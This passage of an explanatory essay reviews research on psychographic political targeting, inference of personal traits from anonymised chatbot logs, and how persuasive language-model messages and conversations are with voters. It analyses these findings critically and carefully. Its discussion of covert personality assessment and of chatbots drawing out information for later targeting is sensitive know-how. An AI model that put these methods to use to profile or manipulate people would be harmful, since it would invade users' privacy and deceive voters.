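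Some of these models' apparent insight is stereotyping. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves and had Meta's Llama 3.3 predict personal traits from the rest. It scored 0.86 on country, against 0.52 for a conventional model, and 0.76 against 0.64 on gender. The two scored nearly the same on age, at 0.51 and 0.48. Llama misclassified about half of the women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It scored only 0.52 on voting preference among 212 of the Indian users, though it did worse when using their Google searches or YouTube histories.

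Most of these experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their results may understate how accurately current models can predict personality. But even a better model can't detect a trait that a person's writing doesn't reveal, and its predictions are compared with questionnaire answers that change from day to day. Accuracy seems more likely to improve from giving models more of a person's writing, or the person's answers to direct questions, than from better models.

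### Asking instead of guessing

The company had to infer personality because, unlike a chatbot, it could not talk to each voter. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, changing the chatbot's instructions nearly quadrupled the correlation. People found the covert personality assessment about as pleasant and natural as a conversation with a chatbot that was only getting to know them.

A campaign's chatbot may not need to predict a voter's personality. It could ask which issue she cares about and what she dislikes about the candidate, then respond to her answer. Cambridge Analytica would have had to infer neuroticism from her likes, then guess from her neuroticism that she worries about terrorism. If she tells the chatbot that she worries about her rent, it needs neither inference. It can also correct itself when she objects, which a finished ad cannot do. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering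 the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jake Teeny notes that people often write to chatbots as if to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them for information that would help target them later.

This is the best argument that language models remove the company's data problem, but it applies only to people who are willing to talk. The participants in the 2024 experiment had signed up for a study and typically spent 19 minutes on it. Most voters won't answer a campaign's survey, so a campaign that relies on asking gets better information about fewer people. The appeal of Kogan's method was that it covered people who had never answered anything.

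### Who can get the data

Cambridge Analytica's method of getting the data no longer works. Facebook made likes private by default within weeks of the 2013 study, according to The Conversation, and the changes it announced in 2014 restricted apps' access to data about users' friends. Public writing is easier to get, and Lee and colleagues collected Reddit comments through the site's ordinary developer interface. But many Reddit users post under pseudonyms, and a campaign can't use a comment to decide whose door to knock on unless it can connect the comment to a registered voter.

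Consent did little to protect Facebook users' data in 2014. The terms of Kogan's app let his firm "sell, licence" and merge what it collected for any purpose, and the friends whose data it took had not agreed to those terms. Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, told a Senate subcommittee that such blanket permissions were normal in the industry. A promise to users could still matter. Kogan's colleague David Stillwell declined to sell SCL his large set of Facebook personality data because he had told his users that it was for academic research.

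Facebook did not pay its £500,000 British fine until November 2019, five years after Kogan's app had gathered the data. Deleting the data didn't fully solve the problem, because a model trained on personal data keeps much of what made the data useful. Zaman and Garimella draw on legal scholars who argue that European data protection law gives people rights over the information a company collects about them, but very little protection against what the company infers.

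Chat logs are now the richest source of personal data. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT, most often about work, education and daily habits. Only about one message in 200 disclosed political views. The logs can still reveal personal information after names are removed. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation.

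A political campaign can't normally read these logs. But as chatbot companies start selling ads, they could let a campaign choose an audience without handing over any conversations, much as Facebook does. Kogan told the Senate that Facebook's own tools were a far better way to target people by personality than his scores.

Zaman and Garimella note that researchers receive some of the chatbot companies' logs and that some of these become public datasets, usually after someone has removed names, places and other explicit identifiers. Anyone using such chats in a campaign would have to work out which voter wrote them. Cambridge Analytica could match Facebook profiles to voters because the profiles included names, birth dates and home towns.

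## Does fitting the message to the person help?

Accurate data about voters is little use to a campaign unless a message fitted to a particular person persuades better than a good message written for everyone. Cambridge Analytica sold psychographic targeting on the promise that fitted messages work better. Most large political experiments have found that personalisation, or changing a message according to data about the person, helps a little or not at all. In the largest one, personal data added less than half a percentage point to a chatbot's persuasive effect. Only a few experiments have fitted messages to personality, and they measured outcomes such as clicks, purchases and opinions of the ads rather than votes.

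The results depend heavily on what researchers compare the matched message with. A campaign that gives up on matching will send everyone its best ad, rather than send extraverts an ad designed for introverts. Matched messages therefore need to beat the best single message, and many experiments don't test whether they do.

### Personality ads on Facebook

Some of the strongest evidence for psychographic targeting comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), published a few months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The researchers ran three Facebook ad campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, only by the pages they had liked, so the researchers used a database of personality tests to find pages popular with extraverts, such as "Making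 People Laugh", or with introverts, such as "Stargate".

The first campaign sold beauty products to British women. Some ads were aimed at extraverts and others at introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both groups. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness to experience instead of extraversion. The third advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The researchers compared the game maker's usual ad, which promised "intense action", with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day.

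Matching the ad to the person produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The absolute gains were much smaller, because hardly anyone who sees an online ad buys anything.

| Product | Alternative ad | Response to matched ad | Response to alternative | Relative gain | Extra responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products (purchases) | Written for the opposite trait | 0.0151% | 0.0098% | 54% | 1 in 18,800 people |
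| Crossword app (installs) | Written for the opposite trait | 0.66% | 0.51% | 30% | 1 in 650 people |
| Puzzle game (installs) | The game maker's usual ad | 0.37% | 0.32% | 15% | 1 in 2,000 people |

These gains can still save advertisers money. The beauty retailer spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched ads and almost £13 with mismatched ones.

But the first two campaigns compared matched ads with mismatched ones, which exaggerates the benefit over sending everyone the better ad. For the crossword app, the ad for conventional people did best among conventional people, 0.96% of whom installed the app. It also did slightly better than the matched ad among people high in openness (0.54% against 0.48%), though that difference could be chance. Sending the conventional ad to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching. For the beauty retailer, sending everyone the ad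 for introverts, which was the better of the two, would have sold to about 0.0136% of people. Matching improves on that by 11%, compared with 54% over mismatched ads, and even the 11% could be chance. This comparison slightly favours the single ad because the better ad is chosen using the final results, but a campaign could do much the same with a small trial.

The puzzle game experiment made the right kind of comparison, but everyone in its audience counted as introverted, so the calmer ad may have done better because it was a better ad in general. Matz and colleagues reported further analysis suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation.

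### Who saw which ad?

Critics led by Eckles raised a more basic objection, that Facebook does not show ads to a random part of the audience. Its software looks for people who seem likely to respond to each ad, so two ads with the same intended audience can reach different kinds of people. A difference in sales may then come from the people rather than the ads. Marketing researchers now call this problem divergent delivery. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns that the ad comparisons that platforms offer do not support the same causal conclusions as randomised experiments.

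The two ads in the crossword campaign reached unequal numbers of people. Among people low in openness, the matched ad reached 18,210 and the mismatched ad reached 8,926. The researchers had spent more on the matched ad in that group, so the uneven numbers don't prove that Facebook's software biased the result.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that the software could cause problems for field studies in general, but thought it highly unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because each ad sold more to the audience it was written for. If the software had found keener customers for only one ad, that ad should have done better with both audiences. To produce the actual result, the software would have had to find keener customers in both matched groups, which is possible but less likely.

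Even if matching caused the extra sales, it may not change votes. About one person in 8,000 bought something from the beauty retailer, and those buyers may have needed little persuasion, whereas party loyalty makes votes hard to change.

### Early political tests

The political experiments published before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, because they used old language models or none. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) came closest to testing the company's theory. The researchers used a language model to estimate how much each of ten real political ads from Facebook would appeal to people high in openness. British participants rated how persuasive they found the ads and took a personality test. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation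 of mismatch between person and ad.

The researchers then asked two OpenAI models to rewrite the ads for people high or low in openness. The effect of matching fell to 0.01 points with GPT-3, where it was no longer statistically significant, and was 0.03 with ChatGPT. The rewriting was easy to automate, but matching helped the rewritten ads less than it had helped the originals.

Simchon and colleagues estimated from a simulation that perfect matching, compared with a typical mismatch, would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, which would be a very large effect in an election. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the middle of the scale, and nobody had measured whether the ads changed their opinions. The researchers defended using ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions.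 Ratings are therefore some evidence of persuasion, but a poor substitute for measuring it.

Other research found benefits too. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and others had ChatGPT write messages that matched people's psychological profiles. People found them more persuasive than unpersonalised messages, and matching also increased their willingness to pay or donate. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used the same pool of Facebook ads as Simchon and colleagues and found that warnings did not remove the benefit of matching.

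In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a better test of what a campaign would do, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. First, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video ads about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, or saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to find the best ad overall and to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on whom. Then they showed each of over 5,000 new people either the best single ad, a random ad or an ad the model had chosen for them.

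Choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding characteristics such as age and moral values didn't increase the benefit. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign. Even so, this is good evidence that targeting can beat a strong generic ad, but much weaker evidence for Cambridge Analytica's approach, which depended on knowing a great deal about each person.

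In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write the messages instead of choosing among existing ones. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote some of them a 200-word argument using between one and nine of those facts, and wrote others a generic argument without any information about them. Across four issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive either.

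The generic messages did clearly better on sanctions against China, moving opinion by 11.94 points, compared with 7.29 for the tailored messages. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe, or write as if everyone in a group were like its most typical member. A tailored message could then come across as a stereotype.

Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding from this that AI can't make personalised messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, noting that they had tested only one model with one set of instructions. Their overall result is also consistent with a small benefit, since the reported *P*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8.

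### Debates with GPT-4

The most striking result in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, arguing a randomly assigned side. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

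When GPT-4 had this information, the people who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who didn't have it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising the odds by 81.2% would turn a 50% chance into 64%, or a 10% chance into 17%, so the figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded an extra 81% of people.

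The 81.2% figure also combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly gives it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds than a human, so the data increased GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219). That would still raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

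An effect this large would matter a lot, but the estimate is uncertain. It comes from comparing about 150 debates with the data and 150 without, and it barely reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.04). Small experiments that only just reach significance are likely to overestimate the effect. Human debaters did no better with the same data than without it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move away from their opponent's view, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes arguing against it. It's hard to know whether the same thing would happen to someone who was only reading or chatting.

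### Larger and newer experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave some of the models the person's starting opinion and the person's reasons for it. For others, they also used data about people's age, gender, ideology and party, either in extra training or through a second model that picked the reply most likely to persuade that person.

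Averaged over all of these methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing, which means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did. This result fits poorly with the theory that persuasion depends on finding the right psychological appeal.

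*Nature* published a related study at the same time, in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This comparison also suggests that the chatbots persuaded people mainly through their arguments, though it doesn't measure the value of personal data.

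*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored messages from GPT-4 with generic ones in two experiments, on immigration and schools, with about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and messages that used people's demographic and political details were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The experiments date from May 2024, though *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) brought them new attention in spring 2026. The experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so the result does not rule out a gain of 0.43 points from tailoring.

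Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested whether personalised social media posts increase donations. They gave Americans a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each with a post written by either a person or GPT-4.5. Some posts were personalised to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a very different kind of reader. In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, a personalised post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and a generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

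The second experiment used new human writers but the same GPT-4.5 posts as the first. Readers rated GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether personalisation helps when it has more time than a single message or chat allows. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the person, and a third had no personal data. People felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, but they felt no closer to the personalised versions than to the one without personal data. After the first day, people who talked to a personalised version reported following its advice less than the others did.

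The cause of that first reaction is unclear. The version with a memory had no stored information on the first day, only instructions to personalise its replies, so the instructions rather than the data may have put people off. The group with the survey-based version mostly caught up by the end of the week. In one exploratory test after the last session, people who had used the version with a memory accepted more of an AI's plausible suggestions. Giving relationship advice is quite different from political persuasion, so this is weak evidence about what a campaign could achieve over months.

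### Why the results disagree

How well tailoring appears to work depends a lot on what it is compared with. Hackenburg and Margetts also had GPT-4 write messages for people using the wrong facts about them, and these moved opinion by 3.12 points. Correctly tailored messages moved it 1.7 points more, though this difference too could be due to chance. Without the generic messages, the experiment would have looked like mild support for microtargeting. Simchon and colleagues, and Matz and colleagues in their first two campaigns, did not compare tailored messages with a generic one.

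Mismatched messages can also do harm, which makes errors in predicted traits more serious. Suppose a correct match gains a campaign *a* points over its best generic message and a mismatch loses it *b* points. If the campaign guesses correctly with probability *p*, matching beats the generic message on average only when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a mismatch loses twice as many points as a match gains, the campaign has to be right more than 67% of the time, and Kogan's scores would have been right about 60% of the time.

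A wrong match could plausibly hurt more than a correct match helps. In the second donation experiment, matching GPT-4.5's posts to the reader did not raise their ratings, but mismatching them lowered the ratings by about 0.4 points out of 7. The mismatched posts were wrong about the reader in nearly every respect, however, and an error about one trait would probably lower ratings less.

The studies also differed in what they changed in the message. Tappin and colleagues chose among ads that already differed, so their model could give different people different arguments. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main point of each message and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments in different words. Cambridge Analytica's ads for John Bolton's super PAC were closer to what Tappin and colleagues tested, because they raised different subjects with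 anxious and agreeable people. Changing the argument may well help more than changing the style, but no experiment described here isolates that difference.

A chatbot that starts with no personal data can still adapt to what a person tells it during a conversation. The 0.43 points in the *Science* study therefore measure the benefit of knowing about the person in advance, not the total benefit of adapting to them. Salvi and colleagues may have found a larger benefit partly because they limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages, which gave it little opportunity to learn about its opponent. The difference could also be due to chance.

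Finally, the studies measured different outcomes, and a message that people like doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of chatbots that asked for donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations. Researchers who collected only ratings would probably have judged the more appealing chatbots to be better fundraisers.

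### What matching could add to a campaign

The evidence suggests that using personal data helps a little on average, and that choosing the right argument for a broad group may help more. No experiment described here has tested the company's full theory by comparing personality-matched political ads with the best single ad and measuring votes. The theory could still be right for some traits or issues. But if personality were the main factor in persuasion, the experiments that measured ratings and sales should have found larger effects.

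Kalla and Broockman put the average effect of campaign contact at 0.13 percentage points. If personalisation increased that by about 5%, as it did the effect of the basic instruction in the *Science* study, it would win over one more voter in 15,000. The 70% gain that Tappin and colleagues found would win over one more in 1,100, and the 11% gain from the beauty ads about one in 7,000. For comparison, Trump's margin in the three states that decided the 2016 election came to about one switched vote in 360.

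This calculation assumes that personal data multiplies a message's existing effect. If it instead added 0.43 points to the effect of any message, it would more than quadruple the average effect of campaign contact. That seems unlikely, because the things that weaken ordinary messages, such as party loyalty and inattention, would also weaken tailored ones.

Newer language models may use personal data more effectively than GPT-4 did, but they should also write better generic messages, so the advantage of personalized messages could grow or shrink. A campaign would gain most by finding out which arguments work on which broad groups, as Tappin and colleagues did. It may need only one fact about each voter to do this, such as party, which campaigns had in their voter files long before anyone collected Facebook likes.

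## Writing messages cheaply and in quantity

A campaign that divides voters by party needs only two or three versions of an ad. Cambridge Analytica proposed to divide them by five personality traits at once, which takes far more writing. If each trait has just two levels, high and low, there are 2⁵ = 32 personalities, and a campaign that wants to address each of them on ten issues needs 320 messages. The work of writing, approving and testing them all is the creative bottleneck. Language models have made the writing almost free but have helped much less with approval and testing, and the company probably had bigger problems than too few messages.

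### The price of 32 personalities

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of producing one video ad at $15,000, a figure that came from practitioners. One ad for each of the 32 personalities would therefore cost $480,000. All 320 ads would cost $4.8 million, most of what Ted Cruz's campaign paid Cambridge Analytica. Written messages are much cheaper but still take time. A copywriter who finished five a day would need 64 working days, and a manager who spent ten minutes checking each one would need 53 hours. Testing every message on 1,000 people, at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume, would add $800,000.

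Dividing voters into finer groups also makes mistakes more common. Kogan's scores were right about any one trait only about 60% of the time. If the errors on the five traits were independent, he would have placed only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of voters in the correct group out of 32, compared with 3% by guessing. A voter misplaced on one trait may still get a fairly suitable message, but much of the extra writing would be wasted.

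### What the company produced

In the work that has leaked, the company made far fewer than 320 messages. Its five ads for Thom Tillis were all about national security. Its pitch document, which Channel 4 News obtained, describes a group of conscientious, agreeable voters in North Carolina who cared most about the economy and education, but the company showed them an ad that presented national security as a family issue. So it varied the tone to suit the voter, but the client chose the subject. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger, 2016) describes two messages about gun rights that its chief executive, Alexander Nix, showed in his best-known sales talk. Anxious, conscientious people would see a burglar's hand smashing a window, while agreeable people who value tradition would see a man and a child out shooting at sunset.

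The numbers for Trump's campaign are much larger. A company presentation, quoted in Political Wire's *Cambridge Analytica's Blueprint for Trump's Victory* (2018), mentions 10,000 different ads. Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, told CBS News that the campaign made 50,000 to 60,000 ads on an average day. In PBS's *Brad Parscale, Trump's 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy "A Gift"*, he put the total between the convention and election day at 5.9 million.

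Most of the ads in these figures were trivial variations on one another. Parscale said that a batch of 50,000 ads might differ only in "very, very small nuances". Grassegger reports that the 175,000 versions Nix boasted about differed mostly in headings, colours, captions and whether they had a photo or a video. Software can produce this many ads from very little material. Ten headlines, ten pictures, ten captions, ten colours and five buttons combine into 50,000 ads, and a small team could make those 45 pieces in a few days. According to Campaigns & Elections' *What Consultants Need to Know About Trump and Facebook*, the campaign connected its own software to Facebook's, which let it place ads in bulk and measure how they did.

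The company's part in this is unclear. The Daily Beast's *Cambridge Analytica's Real Role in Trump's Dark Facebook Campaign* reports that a marketing consultant found evidence that the campaign had used the company's audience lists for some of its ads. That would mean the company helped decide who saw those ads, but not that it wrote them to suit the viewer's personality.

### What language models change

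Language models can vary the argument as well as the colour of the button within minutes. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write personality-targeted ads from a one-sentence prompt that named the product and the trait and asked for one line. A short program could repeat that request for 32 personalities and ten issues.

A campaign is still responsible for what its messages claim. A false statement about an opponent can bring a lawsuit or a week of bad press, and a journalist needs to find only one. Checking 50,000 messages at ten minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work. A second model could do the checking, but the campaign would be responsible for any errors it missed. The campaign could also approve a template and let software vary the details, as Trump's campaign seems to have done, but then the messages can't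 differ very much.

### Are the messages any good?

Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments with ads for an invented phone. In the first, 400 people chose among four one-line ads aimed at openness or neuroticism, two written by GPT-3.5 and two human-written ones from an earlier academic study. The AI ads got 51.1% of the choices and the human ones 48.9%, effectively a tie. In the second, 800 people each saw two complete ads with pictures, and 59.1% preferred the one made with newer AI models. The AI ads did best when they appealed to expert authority or to the phone's popularity. They had no clear advantage when they urged people to hurry before the offer ended.

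The second result is less impressive than it looks. The experiment seems to have used only four pairs of ads, so one or two weak human ads could have produced much of the gap. A researcher had also picked the best of the AI drafts. Many participants praised the colours and pictures, which came from an image generator, so the wording may not explain why they preferred the AI ads. And participants were choosing which phone ad they liked, which is very different from changing their vote.

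*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. It measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of answers within the groups. The models were more persuasive by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a lead of 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 points ahead.

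This is good evidence that the models in those studies were roughly as persuasive as people. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the studies of single messages tested no model newer than GPT-4. The other studies tested conversations, in which models may have more of an advantage.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that larger models wrote more persuasive messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, they had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training) added 1.26 points, so a model with ten times as many parameters would gain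 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points.

Gaining another 2.9 points would require another tenfold increase in model size, and the trend probably exaggerates what further growth could add. The small models did badly mainly because they wrote incoherently, drifted off the subject or failed to argue the assigned side. Once the researchers accounted for these failures, size no longer clearly mattered. The two best models of 2024 already had perfect scores on these basics, and neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which was probably at least 40 times smaller. The researchers had not planned the analysis of these failures in advance, but it explains the pattern well.

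None of the 24 models had been trained specifically to persuade, and such training could raise the limit on how persuasive they can be. In later experiments with conversations, extra training made very small models as persuasive as huge ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). For single messages, though, AI so far mainly gives a campaign competent writing at almost no cost, and an inexpensive model is enough.

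### More versions or better ones

Writing many competent messages helps a campaign only if some are more persuasive than others and the campaign can tell which. Hewitt and colleagues had unusually good evidence on both points. They obtained every test of a candidate's video ads that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had run with the testing firm Swayable in 2018 and 2020. In these 146 experiments, more than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign ads or an unrelated public service video, then answered questions about the candidates.

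| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

(The first standard deviation is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.)

The standard deviations are small in absolute terms, but they average about half the size of the effects, so it is common for an ad to work 50% better than average. People answered right after watching the ads, so the effects on election day would be much smaller.

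It is very hard to predict which ads will work. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as an angry tone, new facts or a female speaker predicted success. Only one of 39 such comparisons gave a consistent result across different elections. "Pushy" ads made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably change voting intentions. Experience doesn't seem to help much. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked campaign professionals and ordinary people to predict which of 172 written messages would persuade. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the professionals didn't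 agree with one another either.

So a campaign that asks a language model for 1,000 ads and lets its consultants choose one will probably get an ad of about average quality.

The best argument for cheap drafting is that a campaign can show each draft to a random sample of people, measure the effect and spend its money on the most persuasive one, instead of relying on anyone's judgement. If the effects of ads follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average effect, the best of 10 should be about 77% more persuasive than average, and the best of 100 about 125% more. Stafford argues that the differences between ads are usually far larger than the gains from personalising them, which would make testing a better use of a campaign's effort than psychographic targeting.

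Hewitt and colleagues simulated the value of ad testing for a Senate campaign that otherwise wins one vote for every $200 it spends on advertising. With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 expected without it. With $5 million, testing added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 expected without it, because a richer campaign can test more ads and then show the best one to more people. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing ads.

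These gains depend on the untested assumption that an ad that does twice as well in a survey also does twice as well in a real campaign. A weaker version of this assumption has some support. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested the same policy ads six months apart, and the ads that did better in the first test tended to do better in the second. An opponent can also run tests, which would cancel some of the advantage.

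Most of these gains were available without AI, but cheap drafting lets a campaign test more ads. Suppose a campaign sets aside $175,000 and tests each ad on 1,000 people. If each ad costs $15,000 to make and $2,500 to test, the campaign can afford 10. If ads were free to make, it could afford 70. The best of 10 ads should be about 77% more persuasive than average, and the best of 70 about 119% more persuasive than average. The winning ad would therefore be about 24% more persuasive with 70 ads than with 10.

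Even 24% is probably too high. A test on 1,000 people often picks the wrong winner when the ads differ by a fraction of a point. The calculation also assumes that AI drafts vary as much as ads from dozens of campaigns. The 720 messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between messages, but they came from 24 models. Seventy drafts from one model might make the same argument in slightly different words.

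### Would more messages have saved the company?

There is some evidence that a shortage of labour held Cambridge Analytica back. It made five ads where its theory called for at least 32, and its spokesman said it made little use of psychographics in Trump's campaign because it lacked time. A language model would have eased this shortage.

But money could have solved the same problem. The Cruz and Trump campaigns each paid the company close to $6 million, and 32 video ads would have cost about a twelfth of that. Trump's campaign already had software that produced more versions than anyone could read. Even if a language model had written all 320 messages overnight, the company would still have sent most of them to people who didn't have the personality they were written for, and it would not have known which ones worked.

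Cambridge Analytica would have learned more by properly testing the ads it had. At Hewitt and colleagues' prices, showing each of the five Tillis ads to 5,000 people, and an ordinary ad about terrorism to another 5,000, would have cost $75,000. John Bolton's super PAC paid the company more than $1.1 million.

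## Persuasion by conversation

Even a well-tested ad can't be adjusted mid-conversation to address a voter's objections. Cambridge Analytica would have needed thousands of canvassers to argue with people one at a time, but a language model can argue with anyone who is willing to type. In experiments, chatbots change opinions more than ads do, and more than expert human persuaders communicating by text. However, most of the change fades within months, and most participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to pay attention.

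### Talking and reading

The largest experiments, in the *Science* study, involved nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. They could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

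Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it, and the message moved their opinions by 6.1 percentage points. Participants who talked to it moved 2.9 points more. With the newer GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. For both models, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message. But nine minutes of chat usually contains far more argument than 200 words, so the extra effect may come from the amount of material as well as the back-and-forth.

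Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction in their earlier experiments. Those experiments were much smaller and covered only two issues and far fewer models.

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in their initial training. Later training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade the person most, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-source Llama models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

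With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A 16-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 16% of people changed sides. If everyone moved from 20 to 36, the average would rise by 16 points, but everyone would still be opposed.

### Voters in three elections

Changing votes is a harder test because party loyalty makes people less likely to switch. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in conversations with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

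In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron. One that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), a referee worried that people might concede a meaningless point or two, moving from 100 to 98, and asked how many had switched.

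Futurism reports that the Harris chatbot changed the vote of one participant in 21 and the Trump chatbot one in 35. These figures probably leave out people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, because the change across all participants was smaller. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with his. The average 2016 campaign ad that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. The chatbots' effect was two to three times as large, but each conversation took about eight minutes.

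The effects in Canada and Poland were much larger. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's.

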